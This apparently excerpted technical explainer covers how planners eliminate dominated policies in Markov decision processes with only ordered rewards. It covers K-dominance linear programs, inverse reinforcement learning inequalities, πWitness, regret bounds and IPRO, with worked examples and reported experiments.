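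The K-dominance program also works for partial rankings. The planner includes only the known comparisons, lets every value vary between 0 and 1, and omits the conditions $u_1 = 1$ and $u_n = 0$. This allows constant rewards, so when the totals are equal, the minimum is never above 0, and a minimum of 0 means weak dominance. With 20 unranked levels between the best and the worst, a program with 22 variables replaces more than a million upper-set comparisons.

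### When a few comparisons replace the program

A linear program over a bounded region always has an optimal solution at a corner of the region. After the planner learns the constraint in the example, the admissible rewards form a triangle with corners $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0.5, 0)$. A policy's values at these corners are $C_1$, $C_2$ and $(C_2 + C_3)/2$. The planner can therefore test K-dominance by comparing two policies' values at the three corners, without solving a linear program. The values are 1, 7 and 8 for $\pi_3$, and 0, 4 and 7 for $\pi_4$.

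This works so well because $n-1$ independent inequalities describe all the admissible rewards: $u_1 \ge u_2$, $u_2 - u_3 \ge u_3 - u_4$ and $u_3 \ge u_4$. The remaining order constraint, $u_2 \ge u_3$, follows from the last two. Further constraints usually cut off some corners and create new ones, and with many levels there can be too many corners to list.

Weng uses a similar idea when a user can rank whole histories more easily than single rewards. In a navigation problem, for example, a designer may find it easier to compare two trajectories than two actions. If the user ranks $n$ histories whose counting vectors are linearly independent, the planner can write any policy's counts as a combination of those vectors and take running sums of the coefficients in the order of the ranking. The coefficients may be negative, but the staircase argument still applies if the histories have equal total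 counts, since the ranking fixes the sign of each step from one history to the next.

### Why the cheap tests come first

When only the order of the rewards is known, K-dominance and the cumulative test give the same result. Adding constraints on the rewards can only rule out reward functions, so a policy that dominates another on cumulative counts will still dominate it however much the planner learns later.

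Running the cumulative test first changes the amount of computation but not the result. With 1,000 policies, testing every ordered pair for K-dominance could take 999,000 linear programs, each requiring far more computation than the cumulative test's nine comparisons of numbers. The planner can ignore policies that the cumulative test has removed, even as parts of a mixture, because it can replace each one with a remaining policy that does at least as well.

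Many of the remaining programs are also unnecessary. One policy cannot K-dominate another that has a higher value under an admissible reward function, so the planner can first check each pair against the admissible reward functions it has already found. If some reward function satisfies all the constraints strictly, the planner can sort the policies by their value under it, from highest to lowest. Any policy that strictly K-dominates another must come earlier in this order, so each pair needs a program in only one direction.

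Adding constraints can overturn a finding that a policy is potentially optimal, but not an elimination. For example, $\pi_4$ was optimal at $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, but the new constraint rules out those values. The planner therefore has to test potential optimality again whenever $K$ grows, but can skip every policy whose previously found reward still satisfies the constraints.

### Testing one policy against the whole MDP

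A policy that survives on a list may still be worse than a policy that nobody put on the list. The planner can compare it with all policies at once by searching over occupancy measures. For a policy with cumulative counts $C_i$ from a fixed starting distribution, the program is

$$\max_{Q,\,g}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} g_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{(x,a)\text{ at level } i \text{ or better}} Q(x,a) = C_i + g_i, \quad g_i \ge 0,$$

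where $Q$ must also satisfy the flow equations for occupancy measures. This is the total-gain program again, with every policy of the MDP in place of the list. If the maximum is 0, no policy strictly dominates the tested one, and the tested policy is optimal for some strictly ordered reward. If it is positive, $Q$ describes a policy that strictly dominates it. No other policy strictly dominates this new one, because such a policy would have an even larger total gain.

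In the two-state example, the policy that always takes $a$ has $C_1 = 0$ and $C_2 = 2$ from state 1. Any use of $b$ in state 1 leads to some steps without reward, which lowers $C_2$ below 2. The policy itself is therefore the only feasible solution, so the maximum is 0 and the policy is undominated.

*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) proves that, for problems with a fixed number of steps, comparing policies on several objectives is equivalent to a linear program with several objectives. It also shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives with strictly positive weights. If the objectives are the cumulative counts, these weights are the gaps between adjacent reward levels.

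By their formulas, the program is also much smaller than a list of policies. With 10 states, 3 actions in each state and 5 decisions, there are $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, deterministic policies. The program has 160 frequency variables and 60 flow equations. The planner adds one gain and one equation for each level except the last.

The dominance constraints of Haskell and Jain have the same form, but their benchmark is fixed in advance and their objective is a separate reward. In their dual program, these constraints give an increasing concave function that assigns values to rewards. When the benchmark is the tested policy's own counts and the objective is the total gain, the dual instead finds a reward function with steps of at least 1 that minimises the difference between the optimal value under that function and the tested policy's value.

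### The inequalities of inverse reinforcement learning

Another test against all policies starts from the rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, so every action in a state earns the same immediate reward. The policy is then optimal exactly when its action in each state leads to next states with at least as high an expected value as any other action does. Songhwai Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive this in a few lines from the Bellman optimality condition, that a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no single change of action improves it.

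Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, extend the condition to rewards that depend on the action as well. With ordinal rewards it takes a compact form. Let $N^\pi(x)$ be the counting vector of policy $\pi$ from state $x$, and let $i(x,a)$ be the level of the reward for action $a$ in state $x$. Then $\pi$ is optimal from every state exactly when

$$\Big[N^\pi(x) - e_{i(x,a)} - \gamma \sum_y P(y \mid x,a)\,N^\pi(y)\Big]\cdot u \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a.$$

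The bracket is the difference in counts between following $\pi$ throughout and taking $a$ once before following $\pi$. The planner knows every number in it, so each inequality is a linear constraint on the values of the levels.

In the two-state example, the policy that always chooses $b$ in state 1 has counts $(1.6, 0, 0.4)$ from that state. Taking $a$ once gives the middle reward and returns to state 1, for total counts of $(0.8, 1, 0.2)$. The bracket is $(0.8, -1, 0.2)$, so the inequality is $u_2 \le 0.8$. For the policy that always chooses $a$, taking $b$ once gives $(1, 0.75, 0.25)$ instead of $(0, 2, 0)$, so the inequality is $1.25u_2 \ge 1$, or $u_2 \ge 0.8$. The two conditions meet at $u_2 = 0.8$, the threshold found earlier.

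A reward of zero everywhere satisfies such inequalities for any policy, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. The scale from 0 to 1 excludes this reward. The planner can also exclude ties between levels by requiring $u_i - u_{i+1} \ge \varepsilon$ for every $i$ and maximising $\varepsilon$. If the maximum is positive, some strictly ordered reward makes the policy optimal from every state. The planner can add any other known constraints to the program.

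This program has at most one variable per reward level besides $\varepsilon$, however large the MDP is. With 1,000 states, 10 actions in each state and 5 levels, it has three unknown values and $\varepsilon$, and 9,000 inequalities for the actions that the policy does not take. The program over occupancy measures has 10,000 unknown frequencies for the same MDP. Most of the computation for the smaller program goes into preparing the inequalities. Oh and Kim give a bound for this step of order $|S|^2|A|$ times the number of reward dimensions, which is about 50 million basic operations here if we count five levels as five dimensions.

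A policy that is optimal from the actual starting state can fail the inequalities, because they also require good decisions in states that the policy never reaches. Leaving out the inequalities for those states might let a policy that is far from optimal pass. This can happen when an alternative action leads to an unreached state where the policy behaves badly, because the action's value in the remaining inequality is calculated from that bad behaviour. Regan and Boutilier avoid this problem by assuming that the process can start in any state with positive probability. A planner with a fixed start can use the program over occupancy measures instead.

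### Ties and rounding

Different policies can have identical counts, so the planner should merge identical vectors before testing. Mifrani and Noll avoid some duplicates by fixing a default action for every state and time that a policy cannot reach.

Duplicates matter for mixtures as much as for pairs. If a list contains the same vector twice, neither copy can have a positive margin, since each always ties with the other. A planner who wants a covering set and removes every policy without a positive margin would lose both copies, even if that vector is the only optimal one for some reward. Once the list has no duplicates, the planner can safely remove all policies without a positive margin together.

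Different vectors can also become equivalent as the planner learns more. If the planner knows that $u_2 - u_3 = u_3 - u_4$, then one $r_2$ and one $r_4$ are worth as much as two $r_3$. The vectors $(2, 3, 2, 3)$ and $(2, 2, 4, 2)$ therefore have the same value under every admissible reward, and each K-dominates the other. The pseudocode for the filter in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* does not specify whether a deleted vector can still delete others. If it can, the filter deletes both of these vectors, so an implementation needs the tie-breaking rule described earlier.

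Rounding errors cause trouble when the planner tests whether a minimum or a margin is at least 0. A solver may return $-10^{-12}$ where the exact answer is 0, so most implementations need a small tolerance. Tolerances can add up, however, because approximate dominance is not transitive. Take three levels, a total count of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, and suppose that three policies have the following values of $(C_1, C_2)$:

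- D: $(5.02,\ 7.00)$
- E: $(5.01,\ 7.05)$
- F: $(5.00,\ 7.10)$

If the filter starts with E, it removes D, which is ahead of E by only 0.01 on $C_1$ and behind on $C_2$. It keeps F, which is ahead of E by 0.05 on $C_2$. It then removes E, which is ahead of F by only 0.01 on $C_1$ and behind on $C_2$. Only F survives, and it falls short of D by 0.02 on $C_1$, twice the tolerance. A longer chain could produce a larger loss. The planner can correct this by comparing every removed policy with the final survivors and restoring any that no survivor dominates within the tolerance.

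A larger tolerance can be reasonable if later calculations correct the mistakes. The algorithm in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* treats a vector as dominated if the minimum is at least $-\mathrm{err}(t)$, where $t$ is the iteration number and $\mathrm{err}(t) = e^{-t}$ in the experiments. This postpones questions to the user while the counts are still rough. The algorithm cannot stop before the 17th iteration, by which time the tolerance is below $10^{-7}$. A planner who filters a finished list has no later iterations to correct mistakes, so tolerances as large as those in the early iterations would be unsafe.

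Requiring a fixed margin can also cause errors. The linear program in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) searches for a reward function that produces a given ranking of policies, with a minimal increment $\varepsilon$ between policies of different ranks. This works if rewards can be arbitrarily large, because multiplying them by a constant can make any positive difference big enough. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the planner cannot do this, and a fixed $\varepsilon$ would reject a policy whose best possible margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Oh and Kim likewise use a small constant to step across the boundary between the reward regions of two policies, which could miss a region narrower than the constant. Maximising the margin and then checking its size avoids the need to choose a constant in advance.

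The counts may be inaccurate if the planner computes them by repeated updating instead of solving the linear equations. With a discount factor of 0.95, the exact total is 20, but after 100 updates from zero it is only about 19.88. Vectors have equal totals only if they come from the same update, and a difference in totals could make one policy appear to dominate another. Checking that every vector has the expected total detects this error before any test begins and takes one addition per level.

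## How are policies eliminated without listing them all?

An MDP with 64 states and 5 actions has $5^{64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{44}$, deterministic policies, so no planner can list them and test them in pairs. A planner can instead build policies backwards from the last step and discard poor partial policies early, or search the admissible reward functions and solve an ordinary MDP for each useful one. Building backwards can find all the undominated policies, while searching the rewards finds a covering set, which may be much smaller.

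### Building policies backwards

For an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps, the standard method starts at the last step and stores the best value for each state. When the rewards are only ordered, a state often has no single best continuation, so the planner stores a set of cumulative vectors instead. To find the vectors for state $s$ with $h$ steps left, it takes an action $a$, picks one vector $C_{s'}$ from the set of each possible next state with $h-1$ steps left, and computes

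$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, C_{s'}.$$

$c(s,a)$ has a 1 for the level the action earns and every worse level. The planner does this for every action and every choice of vectors, then removes each vector that another strictly dominates.

Removing vectors this early is safe because the coefficients $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a)$ are never negative. Suppose the planner has removed $X$ from the set for state $s'$ because $Y$ strictly dominates it. Any policy that continues with $X$ after reaching $s'$ can continue with $Y$ instead. This changes its vector in $s$ by $\gamma P(s' \mid s,a)(Y - X)$, which has no negative component, so the new policy is at least as good under every admissible reward function. Repeating this replacement at every step turns any policy into a remaining policy that weakly dominates it. If the original policy was undominated, the two must have the same vector,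 so the method loses no undominated vector.

In the two-state example with discount factor 0.5, when one step is left in state 1, action $b$ earns the big reward and action $a$ the small one, so $b$ dominates and the planner keeps only its vector, $(C_1, C_2) = (1, 1)$. With two steps left, $a$ gives $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $b$ gives $(1.25, 1.25)$, and neither dominates. With three steps left, there are four vectors, $(0.25, 1.75)$, $(0.625, 1.625)$, $(1.25, 1.5)$ and $(1.4375, 1.4375)$, and the planner has to keep them all.

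| Steps left | Undominated vectors in state 1 | Smallest covering set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |

A planner who needs only a covering set can also remove vectors that a mixture dominates, such as $(0.625, 1.625)$ with three steps left. This is safe by the same argument, because for every reward function some best continuation stays in the set. In this example the covering set has three vectors however many more steps we add. To choose among them, the planner only needs to know whether $u_2$ lies below 0.75, between 0.75 and 0.8, or above 0.8.

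### Why the sets grow

The sets grow because the planner chooses a vector for each next state separately, so the sizes of the next states' sets multiply. With four steps left, action $a$ leads only to state 1, which has four vectors for the remaining three steps. Action $b$ can lead to state 1 or state 2, and state 2 has two vectors, so $b$ produces $4 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. Of the 12 vectors from both actions, two are identical and another is dominated, which leaves 10. With five steps left, $b$ alone produces $10 \times 4 = 40$ combinations. An action with five possible next states and 10 vectors in each would produce 100,000.

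Some of these combinations require memory, because the action depends on earlier states as well as on the current state and the time. For example, one of the ten vectors belongs to a policy that, in state 1 with two steps left, takes $a$ if the process was in state 1 a step earlier and $b$ if it was in state 2.

Policies with memory can be worth keeping because they can add undominated trade-offs to those of deterministic policies without memory. White proved this in 1982, and *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an agent that has two objectives. The agent can collect a package for a reward of $(3, 0)$ or deliver one for $(0, 3)$, and always returns to the same state. With $\gamma = 0.5$, always collecting yields $(6, 0)$ and always delivering yields $(0, 6)$. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate and get $(4, 2)$.

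The backwards method can wrongly discard an action if the planner can only use policies that fix one action per state. Suppose a third action in the same example earns $(1.4, 1.4)$. Always taking it yields $(2.8, 2.8)$, which neither $(6, 0)$ nor $(0, 6)$ dominates. The backwards method would still discard it, because collecting once and then always delivering yields $(3, 3)$. But that policy changes its action after the first step, so this planner can't use it.

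When the process has no last step, the undominated set can even be infinite. In the two-state example, if $u_2 = 0.8$, $a$ and $b$ are equally good in state 1, so every policy, with or without memory, has the same value from that state. All the policies' vectors then lie on the line $0.2C_1 + 0.8C_2 = 1.6$, and no vector on this line dominates another. Taking $a$ for $k$ steps and $b$ from then on gives a different vector for every $k$. Elimination by pairs would keep all of these policies, although the two that always take $a$ and always take $b$ form a covering set.

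### Storing thresholds instead of combinations

When only one reward value is unknown, the planner can avoid most of the multiplication. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) considers rewards that are weighted averages of several basic rewards, with unknown weights. It applies its method to schizophrenia treatment, where patients differ in how much they care about symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. The method applies directly to ordered levels, since every admissible reward function is a weighted average of the $n-1$ threshold rewards.

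With three levels, the only unknown is $u_2$, and the best value in each state is a piecewise-linear function of it. The planner stores the points where the slope changes and the values there, instead of vectors. With three steps left in the two-state example, the slope changes at 0.75 and 0.8 for state 1, and at 0.75 for state 2. The expected value after $b$ can change slope only at these points, so it has three pieces. Combining the two covering sets would instead produce $3 \times 2 = 6$ vectors, and the planner would then have to find the redundant ones.

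Barrett and Narayanan had used such combinations in 2008. Lizotte and colleagues show that combining two sets of sizes $k_1$ and $k_2$ takes about $k_1 k_2$ operations by the earlier method but only $k_1 + k_2$ by theirs. The bound on the number of pieces still grows by a factor of up to $|S||A|$ with each further step. For three basic rewards, which corresponds to four ordered levels, Lizotte and colleagues divide the triangle of possible weights into smaller triangles and get the same growth rate. They give no comparably good bound for more levels.

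Lizotte and colleagues also apply the method to clinical trial data, where the transition probabilities are unknown and they estimate values by linear regression. The estimated value of a treatment is a weighted sum of later values observed in the data, and some of these weights can be negative. Improving a later value can therefore lower an earlier estimate, so the proof that early removal is safe no longer holds. The estimated value also stops being a convex function of the reward weights, which rules out Barrett and Narayanan's method. Lizotte and colleagues instead store every piece of the function explicitly.

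### Eliminating actions

Sometimes the planner can eliminate an action, and with it every policy that uses the action. Lizotte and colleagues call an action dominated in a state if it isn't optimal there for any weights, and globally dominated if this is true in every state. They suggest that a clinic could leave globally dominated treatments off the list of drugs it keeps available.

If the state is a single continuous measurement and there are two basic rewards, each action that is ever optimal is optimal in some region of a plane whose axes are the measurement and the weight. An action's region may not touch the edges of the plane, so checking the edges isn't enough. At the last stage, any such region provably has a "triple point", where the action ties for best with two others. The planner can therefore check the triple points of every set of three actions as well as the edges, and ten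 actions give only 120 such sets. In one illustration, three of the ten actions are never optimal.

In a finite MDP, removing an action that is not optimal for any admissible reward still leaves a covering set, because each state keeps an optimal action whatever the rewards are. If this removes one of three actions in each of 10 states, the number of deterministic policies falls from 59,049 to 1,024. The planner should not do this if it must commit to a deterministic policy before learning the rewards, because the removed action could belong to a compromise like policy C.

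### Searching for a reward that exposes a gap

The second approach works with complete policies. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the optimal value is the maximum of many linear functions, which makes it piecewise linear and convex. Regan and Boutilier noticed the same structure in partially observable MDPs, where the planner knows only the probability of being in each state and a plan's value is linear in those probabilities. They adapted Witness, an algorithm for such problems, to unknown rewards and named the result πWitness.

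The algorithm starts with a policy that is optimal for an arbitrary admissible reward function. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take a policy from the current set, a state $s$ and an action $a$. Compute the occupancy measure that results from taking $a$ once if the process starts in $s$, and following the policy otherwise.
2. Use the margin program described earlier to look for an admissible reward function under which this changed policy is better than every policy in the set. Such a reward function is the "witness".
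3. If there is one, solve the ordinary MDP for that reward function and add its optimal policy to the set. Then look for another witness for the same change.
4. If there is none, go on to the next change, and stop when no change to any policy in the set has a witness.

When the algorithm stops, the set is a covering set. Suppose it weren't. Then for some reward function $u$, no policy in the set would be optimal. Let $\pi$ be the best policy in the set under $u$. Since $\pi$ isn't optimal, changing a single action would make it better under $u$, by the standard policy improvement theorem. The changed policy would be better than every policy in the set, so $u$ would be a witness and the algorithm would not have stopped. This argument assumes that the process can start in any state, though Regan and Boutilier say that the definitions are easy to adjust if it can't.

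In the two-state example, suppose the process starts in state 1 and the algorithm begins with $u_2 = 0.5$. For that value, the optimal policy always takes $b$ and has value 1.6. Taking $a$ once and then always $b$ has value $0.8 + u_2$, which is better whenever $u_2$ is above 0.8. The linear program returns $u_2 = 1$, where the margin is largest. The optimal policy at $u_2 = 1$ always takes $a$, so the algorithm adds it. Now no one-action change to either policy is better than both at any $u_2$, so the search ends with these two policies, which form the smallest covering set.

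πWitness applies directly to ordered rewards. It only needs the admissible reward functions to form a bounded region described by linear constraints, and the order provides these.

However, a witness can be a reward function that gives the same value to levels of different rank. A policy that is optimal for such a reward may be strictly dominated, as $(2, 5, 3)$ was by $(3, 4, 3)$ when the top two levels tied. The planner can prevent this by choosing a policy with the largest sum of cumulative counts among those that are optimal for the witness. Any policy that strictly dominated this one would also be optimal for the witness and have a larger sum, which contradicts the choice.

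### How many policies πWitness finds

Regan and Boutilier show that the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP, the number of reward constraints and the number of policies found, but the number of policies may be enormous. If an MDP has 64 states and 5 actions, each policy has 320 one-action changes to test, so a final set of 6,116 policies requires almost two million linear programs. These programs also get larger as the set grows.

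To see what makes the set large, they generated random MDPs whose states consist of binary attributes. The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute, and each term's value is known only to lie within a random interval. Each attribute adds two reward dimensions, one for each of its possible values. The averages below are for MDPs with 64 states, with 20 random MDPs for each number of reward dimensions.

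| Reward dimension | Policies found | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 759.6 | 1,178 |
| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 |

The longest average time is more than 22 hours. Individual MDPs also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 5,514 policies at dimension 8.

Adding states mattered far less. In a second experiment, they kept a reward they call two-dimensional and increased the number of states from 4 to 64. The average number of policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3, and the running time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. That reward depended on two attributes, so its dimension is 4 by the count used in the table. This would explain why the average of 11.3 is close to the table's 10.2 for dimension 4 and not to its 2.05 for dimension 2. The conclusion that the number of states has little effect holds under either count.

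The average in the first row of the table, 2.05, also looks slightly too high. With a single binary attribute there are only two reward values, so only which one is larger matters, and two policies are always enough. At least one run must have stored a policy it didn't need, perhaps because of rounding.

These figures are only a rough guide to ordered rewards, because the attributes' values had no known order. Four binary attributes leave four unknown differences, and five ordered levels also have four steps between them. But a ranking fixes the sign of every step, while the intervals may allow a difference to be positive or negative. Five ordered levels might therefore need fewer than 6,116 policies in a similar MDP, but none of the experiments discussed here measured this.

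### Stopping before the set is complete

Part of a covering set may be enough if we know how much value could be lost by leaving out the other policies. Regan and Boutilier define the error $\varepsilon$ of a partial set as the largest difference, over all admissible reward functions, between the optimal value and the value of the best policy in the set. If the set in the two-state example contains only the policy that always takes $b$, its error is 0.4, because at $u_2 = 1$ this policy is worth 1.6 and the optimal one is worth 2.

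Regan and Boutilier use such sets to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where maximum regret is a policy's worst possible shortfall from the optimal value. With a partial set, the planner measures the shortfall from the best policy in the set, which underestimates it by at most $\varepsilon$. They prove that the chosen policy's maximum regret is at most $2\varepsilon$ above the smallest possible. If the planner chooses among all policies of the MDP, this bound falls to $\varepsilon$, because the chosen policy's true maximum regret is at most $\varepsilon$ above its computed maximum regret, which can't exceed the true minimum.

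To get a good partial set quickly, πWitness can start from the policies that raised the optimal value most when the algorithm added them. Regan and Boutilier tested this on 30 random MDPs with 128 states and 30 with 256, all with reward dimension 6 and 5 actions. With 256 states, the relative error in the smallest maximum regret fell below 2% after 500 policies, which took under two hours to generate. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough. Computing the regret from these sets took less than half a second, so the policies can be generated once, before anyone answers questions about the rewards.

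However, measuring this error required first computing the exact answer for each MDP. In normal use, the algorithm provides no bound on $\varepsilon$ until it finishes, so a planner who stops early doesn't know how good the set is.

### An error bound at every step

A year later, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* solved this problem with an algorithm that computes the error as it goes. Each policy in the current set is the best one in the set for some region of reward functions. Within that region, the error is the optimal value, which is convex, minus that policy's value, which is linear. The error is therefore convex and largest at a corner of the region, so the planner can find the largest error by solving the ordinary MDP only at the corners. If this error is above the tolerance, the planner adds the optimal policy for that corner and computes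 the new regions.

With three ordered levels, the regions are intervals of $u_2$ and the procedure can be done by hand. In the two-state example without a last step, the planner first solves the MDP at $u_2 = 0$, where always taking $b$ is worth 1.6, and at $u_2 = 1$, where always taking $a$ is worth 2. Both policies are worth 1.6 at $u_2 = 0.8$. Solving the MDP there also gives 1.6, so the error is 0 and the set is complete.

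With four steps left, the first two solutions have the cumulative counts $(1.515625, 1.515625)$ and $(0.125, 1.875)$, and their values are equal at $u_2 \approx 0.795$. Solving the MDP at that point gives a third policy, with the counts $(1.375, 1.5625)$, whose value is about 0.008 higher. Solving it again at $u_2 = 0.75$ and $u_2 = 0.8$ gives no value higher than these three policies already achieve. The planner therefore finds the same covering set of three by solving five ordinary MDPs, without computing the other seven undominated vectors.

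This method needs the tie-breaking rule even more than πWitness does, because with ordered rewards the first corners are the threshold rewards, where most levels tie. With four steps left and $u_2 = 1$, always taking $a$ is optimal and has the counts $(0, 1.875)$. The policy that switches to $b$ at the last step has the counts $(0.125, 1.875)$ and strictly dominates it. A solver that ignores ties could return either policy.

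Regan and Boutilier tested the algorithm on 20 random MDPs with 128 states for each of two reward dimensions. It was faster than πWitness on smaller problems, but its advantage narrowed as the dimension rose from 6 to 8. After 500 policies, the guaranteed error was below 1% of its initial value, and after 2,000 it was close to 0.1%.

The set can also change as the planner learns more about the rewards. New constraints make some policies unnecessary, and the planner can replace them with others without slowing the calculation.

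They tried this on a model of COACH, a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as handwashing. The model has 12 unknown reward dimensions, including penalties for delays and intrusive prompts. They kept fewer than 5% of the potentially optimal policies so that each regret calculation took no more than a second. They also allowed 10 seconds per question for updating the set. With updates, the bound on regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions, and they found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed set, the bound took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and then stalled at about 18%.

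### Crossing from one region to the next

πWitness compares every one-action change with the whole current set, so each test gets slower as the set grows. Oh and Kim avoid this by moving between neighbouring regions of the reward space. For each policy, they compute the inequalities that describe where it is optimal, as explained earlier. They then reverse one inequality at a time to find a reward function just across that boundary, and solve the MDP there. The size of each linear program depends on the MDP and not on how many policies the planner has already found, so the total time grows only in proportion to the number of policies. In their experiments, the method was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness.

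The method applies directly to ordered rewards, but they make duplicate boundaries more likely, which can cause it to miss policies. To cross a boundary, the linear program reverses one inequality and keeps all the others. If two states would switch actions at the same reward values, they produce the same boundary twice. Reversing one copy contradicts the other, so the program finds no solution and the algorithm may miss the neighbouring policy. Duplicates can easily occur when many states share a few reward levels, for instance if a robot faces the same choice in two identical rooms. The planner should merge identical boundaries first.

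Oh and Kim also describe a faster approximate version. It draws a random straight line through the reward space and visits the regions that the line crosses, without solving any linear programs. It repeats this with new lines until it has found enough policies. With three ordered levels, the whole reward space is the line from $u_2 = 0$ to $u_2 = 1$, so a single pass finds a covering set, though it may miss regions narrower than the small step used to cross a boundary.

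They compared this version with πWitness on random MDPs, with a 20-minute limit on each run. With 64 states and reward dimension 4, a complete set had 10,697 policies on average. The line method brought the error in the smallest maximum regret below 5% in 26 seconds and below 1% in 33 seconds. πWitness took 243 seconds to get below 5% and did not get below 1% within the limit. But the line method needed 730 policies to get below 5%, while πWitness needed 72. If the planner will use the set in many later calculations, πWitness's smaller set may be worth the extra time.

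### Changing several actions at once

In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (2016), Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy tried to reduce the number of candidate policies by combining one-action changes. For each state and action, they computed how taking that action once would change the policy's vector of expected counts, which they called the advantage. They then clustered advantages that pointed in similar directions and made all the changes in each cluster together. A policy in an MDP with 128 states and 5 actions has 640 such changes, but clustering produces only one new policy per cluster.

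The sum of the advantages is the effect of making these changes at the first step only and then following the old policy. It isn't the exact vector of a policy that makes the changes at every step, so strictly speaking, each new vector belongs to a policy that depends on time.

After each round, the algorithm keeps only the vectors at the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It also drops new vectors that are very close to old ones or almost no better than them under K-dominance, so the final set is approximate.

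Unlike the other algorithms that search for policies across reward functions, this one needs some adjustment for ordered rewards. Alizadeh and colleagues state that their unknown rewards, unlike Weng's, have no order. For ordered levels, the planner would add the order to the constraints used for K-dominance. It would also need fewer corners, since a corner is the best vector for some linear function but not necessarily for one that respects the order. If the vectors are written as cumulative counts, the planner needs only the corners that are best for some non-negative weights.

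They compared the method with interactive value iteration. Each figure is an average over 5 random MDPs with 128 states and 50 simulated users. With three reward dimensions and the finer of two tolerances, their method stored 154 vectors and needed 16 questions per user, while interactive value iteration needed 42. The errors were similar, at 0.149 and 0.142. However, their method took 14,567 seconds for all 50 users together, while interactive value iteration took 350.

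The results for four dimensions are harder to trust. With the coarser tolerance, the average set fell from 43 vectors in three dimensions to 4 in four dimensions, although adding an unknown reward normally makes more policies potentially optimal. The error rose from 0.34 to 0.55. The approximation probably discarded too many vectors, but the small set can't fully explain the error, because interactive value iteration had an error of 0.52 on the same problems.

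### Finding policies that are never optimal

All the methods that search over reward functions miss undominated policies like C, which a planner limited to deterministic policies may want to keep. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), the algorithm in *Divide and Conquer*, finds them by searching over expected returns instead. It is designed for several numerical objectives, but applies directly to ordered rewards if the objectives are the cumulative counts $C_1, \dots, C_{n-1}$.

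IPRO first maximises each objective separately. With the earlier policies A, B and C, this finds A with $(C_1, C_2) = (5, 5)$ and B with $(0, 10)$. The counts of any other undominated policy must lie in the rectangle between $(0, 5)$ and $(5, 10)$. The algorithm then uses a solver to find an undominated policy that is better than $(0, 5)$ in both counts, and gets C, with $(2, 7)$. No policy can be better than C in both counts, and any policy worse in both is dominated, so the search continues only in the two remaining rectangles, from $(0, 7)$ to $(2, 10)$ and from $(2, 5)$ to $(5, 7)$. If the solver finds nothing in a rectangle, the algorithm stops searching it.

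The upper corners of the open rectangles bound the error at every step. Here $(2, 10)$ is within 2 of B in both counts, and $(5, 7)$ is within 2 of A. A planner who stopped at this point would know that every undominated policy is within 2 of a known one in each cumulative count. With ordered rewards, this also bounds the loss of value, because a policy's value is a weighted average of its cumulative counts.

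Röpke and colleagues also show that the algorithm needs at most $k^d - (k-1)^d$ searches if the tolerance divides the range of each of $d$ objectives into $k$ parts. For $k = 10$, this is 19 searches with three ordered levels ($d = 2$), 271 with four ($d = 3$) and 3,439 with five ($d = 4$).

The difficulty of each search depends on which policies the planner allows. One suitable solver maximises the sum of the objectives subject to a lower limit on each. For cumulative counts, this is the total-gain program described earlier. With randomised policies it is a linear program, but the planner then usually needs only a covering set. For deterministic policies that fix one action per state, the search is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory.

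For this reason, Röpke and colleagues used reinforcement learning as the solver in their experiments, so the exact guarantees no longer hold. They measured each algorithm's error as the distance from the worst-covered undominated policy to the nearest policy the algorithm found, taking the best policies from all runs as the true set. In a game where a submarine trades treasure against fuel, some undominated policies aren't optimal for any weights. Two of the three versions of IPRO found the complete set, while two methods that search over weights had average errors of 5.2 and 28.6. In a mining task designed so that searching over weights is enough, those two methods did better, with an error of 0.42 against 0.54 to 1.11 for IPRO. IPRO also tended to need more training, because it learns only one new policy per search.

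## How many policies does dominance leave?

Pairwise elimination can leave almost every policy it starts with. Weng describes cumulative dominance as "generally not very discriminating", because the inequality has to hold at every level. If it is reversed at just one level, the two policies are incomparable, no matter how small the reversal is or how large the differences at the other levels are.

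For example, with four levels and a total count of 10, the counting vectors $(1, 8, 1, 0)$ and $(1.01, 0, 0, 8.99)$ have first three cumulative counts $(1, 9, 10)$ and $(1.01, 1.01, 1.01)$. The first policy's cumulative counts are much higher at the second and third levels but 0.01 lower at the best level, so it doesn't dominate. The second policy is better only if $8u_2 + u_3 < 0.01$, which requires the second-best reward to be worth less than about a thousandth of the best, but a planner who knows only the order of the rewards can't rule that out.

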